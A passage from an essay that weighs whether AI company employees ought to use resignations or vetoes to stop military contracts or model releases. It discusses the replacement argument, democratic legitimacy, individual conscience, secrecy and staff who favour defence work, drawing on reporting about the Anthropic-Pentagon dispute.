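- Waiting: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 50 = about 1.9

She should act now, even if she loses all her later influence by doing so. If she were certain to keep and use that influence, waiting would be worth 7.5 and she should wait.

An employee who wants to be able to show later that she used her influence could write down now which decision she is waiting for and what she will do, and give the note to a colleague. A binding limit that first appeared in a contract draft after she threatened to resign would be good evidence. So would testimony from a manager, like Helen Toner's account of why OpenAI's board gave way. An unsuccessful threat would also count, because she would have taken the risk. A claim that things would otherwise have been worse is much weaker evidence, though it may be true. In the version of his essay published by Transformer, Turner concedes that Hassabis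 may have averted something worse, but thinks Google's terms were "near the floor of what I imagined possible".

Staying silent also leaves the public less informed. An article in Foreign Affairs about Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, argues that if senior officials were more willing to resign over their convictions, citizens could trust that those who stayed believed in the policy. The same is true of AI companies, where outsiders can't tell a researcher who supports a contract from one who is waiting for a better moment to object.

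### Someone less careful will do the work

1. If this company refuses, another supplier will do the work.
2. The other supplier will be less careful.
3. Refusing therefore achieves nothing, or makes things worse.

Cameron Chell, who runs the drone company Draganfly, makes an international version of this argument. He told Military.com that it would be "beyond naive" to assume that America's adversaries were not developing military AI as fast as they could, according to Dennis (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI*. Chell sells AI-guided drones, so he benefits if people agree with him, but he may well be right about the adversaries. That would be a reason for American forces to have AI, though not for every company to permit every use of it. Turner similarly replies that even if democracies need autonomous weapons to survive, Google could supply AI for the uses it accepts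 and lobby Congress for legal safeguards on the others.

After a refusal at one American company, the work usually goes to another, as when Palantir took over Project Maven. But the work may be delayed or changed as a result.

| Result of a refusal | What it means | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | Another supplier does the same work just as soon and just as well | OpenAI signed a deal within hours of Anthropic's punishment, though signing is quicker than replacing a system |
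| Delay | The customer waits for a replacement | The military still used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after talks had collapsed, which suggests that it couldn't switch at once |
| Higher cost | The customer or its contractors pay to switch | The Pentagon told some contractors to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems, Steptoe reports |
| Lower quality | The replacement does the work less well | Former officials cited the Pentagon's interest in Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of what it loses by excluding the company, MeriTalk reports |
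| Precedent | Later contracts or company rules change | Google banned weapons work after the Maven protest, for almost seven years |

The Pentagon caused some of these costs itself by punishing Anthropic instead of changing suppliers. Lower-quality software may also harm the people objectors want to protect, because less accurate targeting could kill more civilians.

When one company refuses, the company that replaces it may accept weaker contract terms but have better technical monitoring. OpenAI accepted a clause that Anthropic had rejected, but its planned safety software might catch misuse that Anthropic couldn't have seen.

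Suppose a careful company's targeting software would lead to 10 mistaken strikes a year. If the company refuses the contract, the ministry carries out no such strikes for six months, then buys a competitor's software that leads to 12 a year. Refusing reduces the total from 20 to 18 over two years, makes no difference over three, and raises it from 50 to 54 over five. The benefit of the delay is fixed, but the harm from a less careful supplier keeps growing, so refusal looks worse the longer the work lasts. A precedent that led the competitor to accept stricter limits could reverse that result.

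Even if the replacement argument is right, staff may still change their employer's decision. But an engineer who refuses in order to save lives, and not just to avoid taking part, needs some reason to expect that her refusal will delay the work, leave it to a less capable substitute that does less harm, or set a useful precedent.

### Who should decide on lawful military use

1. Elected officials answer to voters for the use of force, and a company's staff do not.
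2. The law already limits what the military may do.
3. A company that withholds its product from a lawful use overrides a decision that belongs to voters and their representatives.

If all this is right, staff should not have a veto over lawful military use, even if they have the power to impose one.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, said that people who want defence companies to restrict their customers more than the law requires want a "corporatocracy". He would let the government decide whom he can sell to, whoever is in the White House, according to *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026). In a Washington Times opinion piece, Leamer (2026) pointed out that radar, jet engines and GPS had come without any "corporate veto power over military use". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, accused its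 CEO, Dario Amodei, of wanting "to personally control the U.S military", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

The legitimacy argument applies to executives as much as to staff, since voters elect neither, so it gives managers no special right to overrule employees who oppose a contract. Luckey's own warning was about corporate executives controlling foreign policy. The argument also has little bearing on releases, because a company that delays a commercial model isn't usually defying an elected government.

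**Freedom of contract.** A company that refuses to sell to the military doesn't stop the military from buying elsewhere. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, observes that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. The Pentagon instead invoked a rarely used supply-chain law. According to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach*, more than 30 former defence officials and technology policy leaders objected in a letter to Congress that the government's power to designate supply-chain risks was meant for foreign adversaries, not for American companies that kept safeguards.

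This reply is weaker when the military has few other suppliers. Reis (2026), in *Design Concept*, gives the example of Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet company, which granted and denied service to Ukrainian and Russian forces at different times during the war. A company in that position can affect a war by declining to serve one side. The legitimacy argument is therefore stronger where the replacement argument is weaker. A refusal takes very little power from the elected government if another supplier can easily do the work. If nobody else can, the refusal may prevent harm, but it also comes much closer to a private veto over defence policy.

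**Individual conscience.** Elected officials can decide that the army should have a weapon without deciding that a particular engineer must build it. Conscience supports a personal right to refuse more strongly than it supports a collective veto, because a personal refusal leaves the company free to assign someone else. If so many people refused that the contract failed, each would still have decided only about her own labour. A group that demands cancellation is also deciding for colleagues willing to do the work.

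**Gaps in surveillance law.** The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). But Amodei was worried that agencies could legally use AI to combine personal data they buy. Legislators wrote much of the law before AI made this easy, so a use being lawful doesn't show that voters approve of it.

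A defender of the Pentagon could answer that Congress can change the law, and that a company shouldn't do so by contract. *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reports that about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the government for regulation. But a new law may take years, and a company has to decide what to sell in the meantime. A contractual limit that ends once Congress acts would address both concerns better than a permanent company veto.

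**Secrecy.** Voters can't hold officials accountable for uses they never hear about. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Secrecy weakens the claim that the public has already decided, but it also weakens the case for a staff veto. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon used its AI. Most of his colleagues presumably knew even less. Members of Congress and inspectors with security clearances could judge classified uses better than employees could, if they had the will and the access.

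Judges may not constrain the military's use of AI either. In April 2026 a federal appeals court declined to suspend one of the designations while Anthropic's case continued. The court was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. If courts defer to officials and officials keep the uses secret, the law constrains the military less than the legitimacy argument assumes.

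Elected officials also have to follow the procedures that legislators set for them. The 17 former national security officials who backed Anthropic argued that Pete Hegseth announced the company's punishment first and found the reasons later. The appeals court's majority disagreed and found "ample support" for the designation, MeriTalk reports. If the former officials are right, winning an election is not enough to make such a punishment legitimate.

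### Staff who support military work

Petitions against military work leave out the people who favour it. In the survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more AI professionals felt positive than negative about Defense Department projects. People can also support defence work while wanting firm limits on it, as Caitlin Kalinowski did when she resigned over OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

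Suppose a company of 1,000 people divides in much the same way over a defence contract, with 380 in favour, 390 neutral and 230 against. If the company holds a vote and the neutral staff abstain, the contract goes ahead. If any 20% of staff can block a contract, the 230 objectors can stop it. If ten nearly irreplaceable researchers threaten to leave, the result depends on what those ten think. The same staff can therefore reach opposite decisions, depending on the procedure, without anyone changing their mind. The proportions would change with the project, since far more researchers object to autonomous weapons than to logistics.

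A workforce that can block a harmful use can also block a beneficial one. Turner's own proposal for Google would have allowed missile defence, which an employee opposed to all military work might want to stop. If that employee succeeded and no other supplier was ready, people might die in an attack that the system could have prevented. Employees who support the work may also have joined for reasons of conscience, so objectors can't assume that they alone are acting on principle.

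Staff can use their power to speed up a release as well as to delay one. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that the vast majority of OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that they preferred a more traditional start-up. Suppose directors want to hold back a model for three months of safety tests, and employees who are about to sell shares threaten to resign unless it comes out on time. A general staff veto would give those employees as much extra leverage as it would give the testers.

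A company could instead let staff delay a risky release or military contract long enough for an outside review, without letting them force either one through. However, a delay could still hold up a useful defence system. A personal right to refuse avoids that problem where the company can separate military tasks from its other work. An engineer who objects to targeting software could move to another project, and the contract would continue with a colleague who supports it.
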